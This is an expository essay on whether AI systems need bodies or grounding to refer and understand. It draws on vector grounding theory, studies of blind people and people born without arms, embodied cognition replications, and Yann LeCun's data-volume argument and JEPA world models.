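Bender and Koller were writing in 2020 about systems that learn from form alone, and fewer of the leading systems fit that description now. Developers have since trained models on images as well as text, paid people to grade the models' answers, and let the models run the programs they write.

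### How words could refer without a body

Some philosophers think that even a model trained only on text can have states that are about the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) is the main defence of this view. A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to predict what text comes next. Through this training, words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors are therefore not arbitrary in the way the characters in Harnad's dictionary are, though this alone doesn't connect them to anything outside language.

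Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding links a representation to sensations and movements, and relational grounding links it to other words. Communicative grounding is the common understanding that speakers establish in conversation, and epistemic grounding is a link to a store of knowledge. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing it is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding would solve Harnad's problem. Cojocariu (2026), one of their critics, agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*.

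To show that sensation and reference are separable, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns from recordings of everything people see, hear and do, and predicts what will come next. Its word for horses would have rich connections to how horses look, sound and feel. But it would still be learning from records of other creatures' encounters with horses, as a language model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such a model would know far more about how the world works than one that had only read about it. They treat this as a difference of degree and deny that it settles what either model's words refer to.

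Text preserves some of the world's structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite experiments in which researchers predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' internal states more accurately than chance. In another experiment, researchers showed GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, some colour names together with the numbers that define those colours on a screen. It then gave good numbers for other colour names. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes the general process, in which people's habits of referring to things leave traces in language that training can turn into stable numerical relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that matching the world's structure is enough for reference, because it is too easy to find some mapping between two sets of things.

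The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions. The first is that a state of the system must carry information about something in the world, although the chain between them can be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from other people, some of whom had contact with the material. A language model would be one more link in this chain.

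The other condition is that evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information. This makes it possible for the system to be wrong. The ice on a puddle carries information about the temperature, but nothing selected it for that, so it can't get the temperature wrong.

Predicting the next word seems to be a task only about words, so Coelho Mollo and Millière point to a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question, usually by standards that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The internal states that survive this process do so partly because they help the model give true answers, and whether those answers are true depends on the things they describe, such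 as uranium.

Some evidence suggests that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough for a system to represent what the text describes. Researchers trained a small model only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown. Keeping track of the pieces helped it predict the next move.

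The argument from human feedback seems the most doubtful. The people who rank a model's answers reward what they believe, so training will favour any mistake that most of them share. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that reference doesn't require accuracy, since an animal can represent predators even if it often flees when none are there. Cojocariu objects that this kind of theory gained its credibility from the case of animals, which evolved under pressure to feed and flee, whereas developers select a language model for the adequacy of its language. On his account, the model's connection to the world merely derives from the raters'.

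Developers also train models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that runs or a valid proof, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But code and proofs are very different from physical things like horses and uranium, so this training helps least with the words that worried Harnad.

The account may also attribute reference to too many systems. When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their paper on the Brains Blog in 2026, a commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, pointed out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide them successfully. By this standard, the controller of a heating system seems to refer to the temperature. Perhaps it does, but then reference requires much less than understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large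 language models* (2023) raises the question of what reference gains us if it isn't evidence of understanding. Reference still matters to the argument over bodies, because if a text-trained system can refer to things, a critic can't explain its failures by saying that its words aren't about anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In Google's SayCan project, a language model broke down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the robot contributed nothing to the meaning of the model's words. They also argue that training on pictures doesn't guarantee reference, because CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, had no obvious source of the standards of success and failure that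 reference requires.

They are more favourable to an experiment in which an agent explored a simulated room, received the names of unfamiliar objects, and then earned rewards for following instructions such as "pick up a dax". They have little doubt that the agent achieved reference, at least to virtual things, because its success with the objects shaped how it represented their names. In their 2026 post, they see a similar change in recent vision-language-action models such as Google's Gemini Robotics. These neural networks turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, and their training preserves internal states that help the robot act successfully. So where a body does help with reference, it can be one that engineers already know how to build or simulate.

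### Grounding without embodiment

The computer scientists Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that intelligence needs a connection to something beyond symbols, and deny that this has to involve a body. By embodiment they mean spatial presence in the physical world. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what will happen, understands causes and learns from experience.
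2. Prediction doesn't require grounding, but motivation, understanding causes and learning from experience do.
3. None of the four requires embodiment.
4. Therefore, intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment.

They defend the list of four abilities by arguing that an agent with all four would satisfy each of five established definitions of intelligence. They add that prediction alone would satisfy none of these definitions, and conclude from this that grounding is necessary.

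Every ability on the list comes in degrees. A program that learns chess by playing against itself has a goal, predicts what will happen, discovers the effects of its moves and learns from its games. It has all four abilities, but only within chess, and hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent. One of the five definitions requires an agent to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which takes much more. So the argument makes it plausible that some intelligence is possible without a body, but it doesn't settle how much.

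The claim that an agent can understand causes without a body is fairly convincing. Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent learns about causes by acting and observing the results, and that a digital environment with consistent rules is enough for this. A program that changes a line of code and runs it again, for example, learns what the change causes. This is the loop of perception and action that Brooks wanted, without a physical body. Someone who counts simulated bodies as bodies might say that such an agent has one, in which case part of the disagreement is about what "body" means. Still, the agent learns mostly about software this way, and may know little about physical causes, such as what makes glue fail.

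Their main example still depends partly on a human body. They imagine a language model on a server that has internet access and the goal of earning a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares the returns, and does more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human contributes no ideas but transfers money, verifies identity and gets past the checks that websites use to exclude bots. The example supports the view that an intelligent agent doesn't need its own body, but it doesn't show that the agent could manage without help from someone who has one.

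Ma and Narayanan also consider an objection close to Heylighen's, that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for reality. They reply by citing the sampling theorem, which shows that a computer can reconstruct a continuous signal from separate samples taken at twice the signal's highest frequency. For a sound with nothing above 20,000 cycles per second, for example, about 40,000 samples per second are enough. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks digital systems can't represent a continuous world. But the theorem doesn't help with signals that nobody has sampled, and people have recorded much less of what hands feel than of what eyes see.

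The two of them concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because a consistent simulated environment is hard to build. They also allow that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, a feel for how things move and behave. They maintain only that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That claim is plausible for proving theorems but false for running a building site. As for whether embodied AI will come first, language models have already made a lot of progress without bodies, and even Brooks has remarked that they succeeded without the grounding he expected.

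Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, argue that the greatest human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, depend on embodiment and self-awareness as well as on language, invention and complex inference. They attribute the current limitations of chatbots to a lack of embodiment and an apparent lack of awareness. But every composer and physicist so far has had a body, so we can't infer from human achievements alone which ones required a body.

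In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists grounding among 23 requirements for general intelligence, and argues that higher benchmark scores don't show that a system has met them, since the benchmarks don't test for all of them. Bakshi tries to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans merely happen to have. That is the right distinction to aim for, but it is hard to draw because, as Bakshi acknowledges, humans are the only example of general intelligence available for study.

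Lisa Miracchi, a philosopher at a Santa Fe Institute workshop, argued for a closer link between meaning and ability. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) explains the issue with two species of frog that have similar brain circuits. One species uses the circuit to detect flies and the other to detect ants, so the same signal means "fly" in one frog and "ant" in the other. If a surgeon swapped the circuits, both frogs might behave as before, which suggests that the meaning has no effect on what the frogs do. Miracchi disagrees, arguing that real animals keep track of things through many mechanisms that respond to context and feedback, so that the thing itself plays an active part in the animal's thinking. The other participants were divided. If she is right, systems that have never dealt with the things they talk about might make errors that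 reflect this lack of contact.

### How people and models rate words

Psychologists can look for such differences by asking people and models about the same words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this for about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They took the human ratings from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some ratings cover qualities such as how pleasant or concrete a word seems. Others cover how much people experience the thing through a particular sense or through action with a particular part of the body. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, according to a press release from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2025).

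The models matched people most closely on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less closely on sensory features, and least on motor features, where the similarity was minimal. One would expect this order if writing preserves some kinds of human experience better than others. For example, people often write about whether funerals are sad but rarely about which fingers they use to open a jar.

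Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual features. Companies change many things between models, so the images may not be the only reason, but an improvement in visual features in particular points to them. It also suggests that at least part of the gap comes from missing data, since the images seem to have helped without giving the models living eyes. Recordings of movement might reduce the motor gap in the same way, though this is a guess until someone tries it. The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and current systems, which learn from more kinds of data, may well come closer to people.

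A gap between a system's ratings and people's does not necessarily mean that the system is worse at solving problems. When people rate climbing as something done with the hands and legs, they are describing what climbing is like for a creature that has them. A system without legs has to guess what people would say. It might guess badly and still choose the right rope, or guess perfectly just by remembering that climbers use their legs, yet be unable to help someone stuck on a cliff.

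Ratings also cover words one at a time, while solving a problem mostly requires combining facts. To work out whether a ladder will slip, an engineer needs to know its angle, the load and the friction at its feet, but not how strongly the word "ladder" brings legs to mind. The result may also depend on how the question is asked. A model might answer sensibly when asked directly what an object feels like, but make little use of this knowledge when it writes freely.

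But the gap probably would matter for some problems. A surgeon teaching a student to tie off an artery has to convey how tight is too tight, and a system that poorly understands what hands do might explain this badly. We should expect this weakness to matter most in questions about tools, sport, craft and nursing, and least in mathematics.

### What success in mathematics shows

Mathematics is one test of how far a system can get without a body. Ma and Narayanan cite two programs that made mathematical discoveries. One, from 2022, learned by trial and error to find faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The other, from 2024, used a language model to search for useful programs. Both worked without a body, but neither comes close to general intelligence.

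These results count against the view that abstract reasoning always depends on the reasoner's own ability to sense and handle things. Even if mathematicians developed their ideas of number, line and limit through bodily experience, as a critic could argue, the programs benefited from that experience without repeating it. Whether or not the programs mean anything by their symbols, they made the discoveries without a body. The argument from meaning therefore doesn't show that lacking a body would even delay computer-based work of this kind.

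Mathematics also suits a system trained on text unusually well. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the meaning of a logical word like "and" may consist entirely in its relations to other expressions, with no object in the world to connect it to. The same may be true of much of mathematics. A person can arguably know what seven is just by knowing how it relates to all the other numbers, but may not learn how vinegar tastes from reading everything written about it.

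Success in mathematics is therefore very weak evidence about physical understanding. A problem in a mathematics test includes all the relevant information, whereas someone doing physical work has to notice what matters, such as a wet floor. A system might derive the exact curve of a hanging chain and still have little idea how a rusty chain will behave when somebody pulls on it. A high score also doesn't distinguish what a model learned by reading from what it may have learned from images, code or human feedback.

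## What people with missing senses or limbs show

Language models differ from people in so many ways that it is hard to tell which of their mistakes come from lacking a body. People born blind or without arms are easier to compare with other people, because they lack one kind of bodily experience and have nearly everything else. If intelligence depends on rich bodily experience, their thinking should be impaired.

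If concepts depend on bodily experience, people who lack a sense or a limb should understand some things less well. How much less depends on the version of the claim. On a strong version, concepts consist largely of traces of seeing and doing, so a person blind from birth should have no real idea of what a glance is, and someone who has never had hands should struggle to understand what a person threading a needle is trying to do. On a weaker version, bodily experience helps but other things can partly replace it, so a person without it should lose some speed or detail. Only the strong version would make a body a condition of intelligence.

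### What blind people know about appearance

The English philosopher John Locke held that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow could repeat the sentence but might take "yellow" to mean the way the petals feel.

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old called Kelli. As Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kelli knew that colours belong to physical things and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. She also knew the colours of some familiar things, such as milk, grass and her golden dog. Landau and Gleitman also found that young blind children understand that someone can look without seeing. Other studies found that blind adults know that staring lasts longer than peeking and that orange is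 more like red than like blue.

Kim and colleagues wanted to know how far such knowledge extends and where it comes from. They tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and recruited another 35 sighted people online for comparison. The blind and sighted participants ranked animals by size and height. They also sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in print or Braille, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

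The researchers then compared how often each group had put each pair of animals together. The correlation between the two groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

The blind participants did worst on colour, but they should have done best on it if blind people learn about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them. Colour is the easiest of the three to describe. The sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their descriptions of shape were long and varied.

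Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. When participants had to say whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich was the odd one out in shape, 65 per cent of the sighted group chose the parrot, but 63 per cent of the blind group chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, which is a reasonable guess about a mammal. The same kind of reasoning led most blind participants to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, as fish generally do. Shark scales are too fine to see easily, and most sighted participants said that sharks have skin.

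The researchers admit they can't fully rule out another explanation, suggested by Locke's writings. Blind people know many shapes by touch, so they can use the word "round" as well as anyone can, but they have no memory of white to connect with the word "white". If knowing about kinds of animal is enough to work out their shapes, a machine could learn a great deal about shape by reading. If Locke was right, a machine that had never sensed anything might understand shape no better than blind people understand colour.

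The blind participants did miss some detail. They agreed with the sighted that elephants and giraffes are taller than lions, but only the sighted consistently ranked giraffes as taller than elephants. Familiarity through touch seems to reduce such differences. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people gestured relatively less often than sighted people for words for animals and things too big to handle, but not for words for things people pick up and use.

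None of this looks like a large intellectual loss. The blind participants in the animal study had spent an average of 15.5 years in education. The researchers recruited them at a convention of the National Federation of the Blind and matched the sighted group to them, so the study doesn't show how blindness affects education in general. But a theory on which thought requires sight has to explain how anyone blind from birth gets that far. Recent evidence also suggests that blind people are better than sighted people at understanding sentences with difficult grammar, according to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, possibly because the part of the brain that normally handles vision helps them with language instead.

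### Recognising actions without the limbs to perform them

Some psychologists have made a similar claim about movement. In their theory, motor simulation, we recognise what other people are doing by silently imitating them. Watching someone play a guitar would trigger the commands that move our own hands in the same way, and we know what those movements are for. The theory became popular after neuroscientists discovered mirror neurons, cells in the brains of macaque monkeys that seemed to match observed actions with the monkey's own.

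A person born without arms has never played a guitar by hand and has no motor commands for doing so. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, compared eight people born with missing or shortened arms with 27 people with ordinary limbs. Three of the eight had no arms or hands. Most of the others had shortened arms or a few fingers, and one had working hands close to the shoulders.

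In the first experiment, the participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as cutting with scissors. They first saw a third of a second of each action, then a longer clip at each step until they could name it. The people without arms needed, if anything, slightly less information, with a median of 4.3 steps compared with 4.7 for the others.

In the second, harder experiment, participants saw only 12 moving dots marking an actor's head and main joints. The seven people who lacked arms but had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 other actions, while the comparison group recognised 14 and 17. One woman, born without arms or legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when the actor was visible.

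Motor experience seems to help when there is very little to see, as the weaker version of the claim implies. Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded from an earlier study of five of these people that the visual system could interpret even the dots without motor experience. They changed their minds after testing three more people and reanalysing the results. Earlier studies had found that people with missing or paralysed limbs recognise actions as quickly as anyone else. But Vannuscorps and Caramazza warn that the test used in those studies had only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting even a large deficit in one person, so it could easily have missed a small loss of speed.

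Another experiment shows that a supposed sign of bodily thinking doesn't require experience of moving one's own hands. When people judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand, they take longer if the hand is in a position that would be awkward to adopt. Psychologists commonly took this to mean that people solve the problem by imagining moving their own hands. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man, DC, who was born without arms and had never felt phantom ones. He was as fast and accurate as the comparison group, and awkward positions slowed him down in the same way.

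The usual objection to such cases is that the people may have compensated. Some people born with facial paralysis recognise other people's expressions efficiently, but *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* allows that they may have developed unusually good visual systems. If so, we can infer little from their performance about how most people recognise a smile. It still counts against the claim that a person must be able to smile to recognise a smile, because a single exception refutes a claim of necessity.

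All of these people could still act on their surroundings and see what happened. A child who had hardly been able to move since infancy would be a harder test, because that child would have had little experience of acting and perceiving the result. None of these studies tested reasoning in such children. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* reports that paraplegic adults recognise the sounds of leg actions as well as other people do, but adults with spinal injuries are a poor substitute for these children because most of them walked for years before they were injured.

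### The action-sentence compatibility effect

Much of the evidence for embodied cognition comes from laboratory experiments on people with ordinary bodies. One of the best-known results is the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. People read a sentence that describes movement towards them, such as "Art handed you the pen", or away from them, such as "You handed Art the pen". They then indicate that the sentence makes sense by moving a hand to a button that is either nearer to them or farther away.

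Glenberg and Kaschak found that people responded faster when the two directions matched. In their first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds in a task that took about 1.8 seconds. They thought that people understood the sentence partly by simulating the movement, which prepared the hand to move the same way.

*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect. Kaschak and Glenberg, who had discovered it, both took part. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance and committed to treating any effect under 50 milliseconds as too small to support the theory. Eighteen laboratories recruited 1,492 people, of whom 1,278 remained after exclusions such as left-handers and people who made too many mistakes.

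The participants held down a key while a sentence played through headphones. If the sentence made sense, they let go and pressed a nearer or farther key, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. For sentences about movement towards them, native English speakers let go after an average of 1,928 milliseconds when they had to press the nearer key and 1,929 when they had to press the farther one. For sentences about movement away, the averages were 1,941 and 1,942. The direction of the response made a difference of about one millisecond for both kinds of sentence. None of the 18 laboratories found a statistically significant effect.

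Morey and colleagues did not think this refuted embodied cognition, because other evidence, including brain scans, also links language with the motor system. Körner, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, defend a weaker form of the effect itself. They argue that it is small and depends on timing, citing a meta-analysis in which it appeared after short delays and reversed after longer ones. They also note that participants in nearly every laboratory seemed to fall into two clusters, one with the expected effect and the other with its opposite. They speculate that some people prepared their response earlier than others, so the two effects cancelled out.

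That may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact. An effect that reverses when the delay is longer also seems unlikely to be essential to understanding, since people presumably still understand the sentence when it reverses. In the replication, participants judged the sentences correctly about 97 per cent of the time, whether or not the directions matched.

Körner and colleagues also describe an experiment on learning from words alone. Some participants read that a "mende" was a head with electrodes implanted in it, and others that it was a mechanical foot. All then judged sentences such as "You scratch your mende" by moving a hand up or down, and responded slightly faster when the movement matched the position of the body part they had read about. If the result is sound, a definition was enough to connect a new word with movement, though only for people who already knew about heads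 and feet.

### Which findings have held up

Some other findings have survived large replications. One comes from a task in which a cartoon character called Bob likes one animal and dislikes another, and participants put the good animal in a box on one side of him and the bad animal in a box on the other. Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go*, repeated the task with 2,222 people in 12 countries and found that 61 per cent of right-handers put the good animal on the right and 58 per cent of left-handers put it on the left. This supports the idea that people associate good things with the side on which they act more easily. But about two-fifths of the participants chose the opposite side, and presumably understood the word "good" just as well.

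Evidence is mixed on whether readers picture what a sentence describes. In one common task, people read a sentence and then say whether a pictured object appeared in it. If they picture the scene, reading about an egg in a frying pan should make them respond faster to a picture of a broken egg than to one of a whole egg. *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension* (Zwaan and Pecher, 2012) reproduced this effect for objects' shape and, less strongly, for their orientation. It also found that people responded faster when the colour matched, whereas in the original studies they had responded more slowly. A later project with nearly 4,000 participants, *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025), found no compelling evidence of the effect for orientation.

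The most useful result may come from teaching. Körner and colleagues report that young children understood a story about a farm better when they acted it out with toys as they read. The benefit didn't carry over to new stories without toys until the children had also practised imagining the movements. So handling things can help a person learn, but this doesn't show that it's necessary for learning.

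### What the defenders can still say

The experiments count against the strong version of the claim, at least for any single sense or limb, but are largely consistent with the weaker version. A defender of embodiment can reply that nobody in these studies lacked a body. The blind participants could hear, touch things and walk around, and the people without arms could see. They all had living bodies that got hungry and tired, and they grew up with people who looked after them and talked to them. They also had human brains, which evolved in animals that moved and sensed. The cases show that a mind can do without one sense or kind of limb, but it doesn't follow that it can do without all of them.

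This is a good reply, and some of the evidence supports it. If Locke was right about shape, the blind participants did well partly because they could touch things. The brain may also contribute a lot. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that people born blind still have brain networks specialised for thinking about living things. Evolution may have prepared these networks, although language could also have shaped them. Even Helen Keller, whom Turing cited to show that a pupil can learn without sight or hearing, had both until she was about a year and a half old, and later learned language through her teacher's touch.

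The human cases therefore can't show that a computer with no senses could become intelligent, because no person comes close to having no senses. Models trained only on text come much closer, so their abilities are more direct evidence, even though they learn from text written by people with bodies.

Critics who give this reply can no longer argue that a machine can't understand grasping because it has never grasped anything, since the same argument would apply to a person born without arms. They have to say that a mind needs at least some channel to the world, or that it needs something else these people had, such as a living body, an upbringing or an evolved brain. If almost any rich channel will do, the requirement leads at most to a delay. A barrier would have to come from one of the other things, and these studies can't show whether any of them is necessary, because every participant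 had all of them.

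## Sensing: what can be learned about the physical world from text, video and simulation

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that by the age of four a child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model reads during its whole training. He concludes that text alone is too poor a source for a machine to learn how the physical world works. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models.

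LeCun doesn't doubt that machines will eventually surpass humans. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that intelligence can't appear without grounding in some reality, though that reality might be simulated. If he is right, developers need different data and methods, and perhaps more time.

### Counting the bytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and has about 2 million nerve fibres running from the two eyes to the brain. LeCun (2024) assumed in *Objective-Driven AI* that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second, so the eyes would deliver 20 million bytes per second and about 1,150 trillion bytes in four years. He assumed that a language model trains on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at 2 bytes each, or 20 trillion bytes in total. On these assumptions, the child has seen more than 50 times as much data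 as the model, and passed the model's total after 278 waking hours.

LeCun has since changed three of these numbers to 1 byte per second for each nerve fibre, 30 trillion tokens and 3 bytes per token (LeCun, 2025), and he kept these figures in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026). The child's total is now about 115 trillion bytes and the model's is 90 trillion, so the ratio has fallen from about 58 to 1.3. The lower rate per fibre reduced the ratio by a factor of 10, the larger number of tokens by 3 and the extra bytes per token by 1.5. The child now passes the model's total after 12,500 waking hours, shortly after turning three.

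The extra tokens presumably reflect larger training sets, but most of the change comes from a lower guess about nerve fibres. Other estimates of how much data the fibres carry vary just as widely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiply a million fibres per eye by 50 electrical pulses per second and 2 bits per pulse to get an upper limit of 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate of about 10 million, which other researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. *The restless brain* gives only 1 million, of which about 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal.

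The table applies each estimate to both eyes over 16,000 hours and compares the result with 90 trillion bytes of text.

| Estimate | Million bits per second, each eye | Child's total by age four (trillion bytes) | Ratio to the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Meister (upper limit) | 100 | 1,440 | 16 |
| LeCun, 2024 | 80 | 1,150 | 13 |
| Xie and Alanwar | 10 | 144 | 1.6 |
| LeCun, 2026 | 8 | 115 | 1.3 |
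| *The restless brain* | 1 | 14 | 0.16 |

LeCun's revised figure is close to the guinea pig estimate, so it may well be the better of his two figures. But if the lowest estimate is right, the model was trained on about six times as much data as the child has taken in through sight.

### What the bytes are worth

Even an exact count of bytes wouldn't measure knowledge. By LeCun's revised figures, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes and learns next to nothing. Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, suggested to him that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may contain much more than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that the environment is still far richer than anything language can express. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he also argues that video is redundant but full of information about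 how the world works.

He is right that redundancy isn't a fault in itself. Patterns are a form of redundancy, and pure noise has nothing to learn because it has none. But a fair comparison would compress both the text and the child's visual data. Zheng and Meister use an estimate that English contains about 1 bit of information per character, so 90 trillion bytes of text might shrink to about 11 trillion. Nobody knows how far a child's visual experience would shrink if we kept only what teaches the child something.

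Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second at about 1 bit each. World-class players of memory games and blindfolded solvers of Rubik's cubes are within about a factor of two of that rate. At 10 bits per second, four years of waking life come to 72 million bytes, roughly the plain text of a hundred novels. The language model could then have over a million times as much data as the child.

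Zheng and Meister also doubt that the brain stores much of the rest. In one set of experiments, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so the edges the kittens saw spanned about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180. Zheng and Meister calculate that a brain that adapted perfectly to this change would have learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

But 10 bits per second measures choices, and a child learns more than how to choose. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the figure covers only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, while much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the body's structure, low-level control by the nervous system and sensory feedback. A person crossing a rocky beach uses a lot of visual detail without making any decision that an experimenter would count. LeCun's figure, which includes nearly everything that enters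 the brain, is more than a million times Zheng and Meister's, which includes little except decisions. The amount that matters for understanding the physical world is presumably somewhere in between.

Blind children are a better test of LeCun's argument than any of these estimates, because they get none of the visual data. Xie and Alanwar cite a table from the 1980s that puts touch at about a million bits per second and hearing and smell at about 100,000 each. At those rates, a blind child takes in about 9 trillion bytes in four years, a tenth of the model's training text. Yet blind adults understand the world well, so the volume of sensory data does not determine how well someone understands it.

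Recorded video weakens an argument based on data volume even further. LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. If a machine needed only as much visual data as a child receives, any large company could supply it within hours. His argument may show that text is not enough, but a camera can fill that gap without a body.

### The case against language models

LeCun has other objections to language models besides the count of bytes. He told Fridman that an intelligent system must understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and that language models can do these things in a very primitive way at best. In 2026 he told researchers interested in human-level AI, "don't work on LLMs".

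In 2024 LeCun supported this with an argument about errors. A language model produces one token at a time, and if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1 per cent, a 100-token answer would be right about 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. He concluded that such models are "doomed" without a major redesign.

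The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Models that check their work can recover, just as a mathematician can notice a mistake in a proof and correct it. Later results also count against the argument. In 2024 LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models weren't good for, but by April 2026 he was asking why AI could write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but still not clear a dinner table.

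The question is fair, and other researchers share his doubts. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop on neuroscience and AI, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan predicts that the first genuinely human-like AI will appear by the mid-2030s and will not be a language model. He thinks it will need continual learning, the ability to simulate outcomes internally, and some form of embodiment. But he expects AI that can do most economically valuable work to come from systems much more like today's. A machine could be superhuman at computer-based work without being human-like in Kanan's sense.

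### How a world model learns and plans

LeCun wants to replace language models with world models that learn mainly from video. Training a network to predict the next frame of a video is harder than training one to predict the next token of a text. A language model only has to give a probability to each token in a fixed vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible frame. LeCun's example is a camera panning around a room. A network might learn to predict another wall, but it can't predict what painting hangs there or how the carpet looks. If training penalises every wrong pixel, the prediction with the lowest expected penalty is a blurry average of all the possibilities.

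Video generators have become much sharper since his team first tried this, so the problem isn't as hopeless as he suggested. His other objection still seems good. Most of the detail in a picture makes no difference to what a robot should do, so a network that uses its capacity to model the carpet is partly wasting it.

His alternative is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the scene rather than the pixels. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is the video version. Training works roughly like this:

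1. Researchers take a video clip and hide parts of it.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns the incomplete clip into a list of numbers, and a similar encoder does the same for the complete clip.
3. A third network, the predictor, uses the first list to guess the second.
4. The researchers' program adjusts the networks to make the guess more accurate.

The encoders can leave out the carpet because the process doesn't require them to reproduce it. They could also leave out everything else by giving every clip the same list of numbers. Every prediction would then be correct, but the lists would contain no information about the clips. Researchers call this collapse and prevent it with additional training rules, such as one that favours lists containing a lot of information about the clip.

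After this first stage, the model can predict what tends to happen but not what a particular action would cause. The second stage uses recordings of robots, which contain camera images and the robot's movements. The predictor now receives the current summary *s₀* and an action *a₀*, and learns to predict the next summary, *s₁*. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Meta's researchers used over a million hours of internet video for the first stage and "a small amount" of robot data for the second.

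To plan, the program needs a picture of the goal, such as a cup standing on a shelf. It encodes the picture as a summary, *g*, and picks a candidate series of actions. The predictor works out *s₁* from *s₀* and *a₀*, then *s₂* from *s₁* and *a₁*, and so on to the end of the series. The program measures how far the final summary is from *g*, changes the actions to shorten the distance, and repeats this until it finds a good plan. The robot normally carries out only the first action or two before looking again and replanning, because the cup may not have moved quite as predicted.

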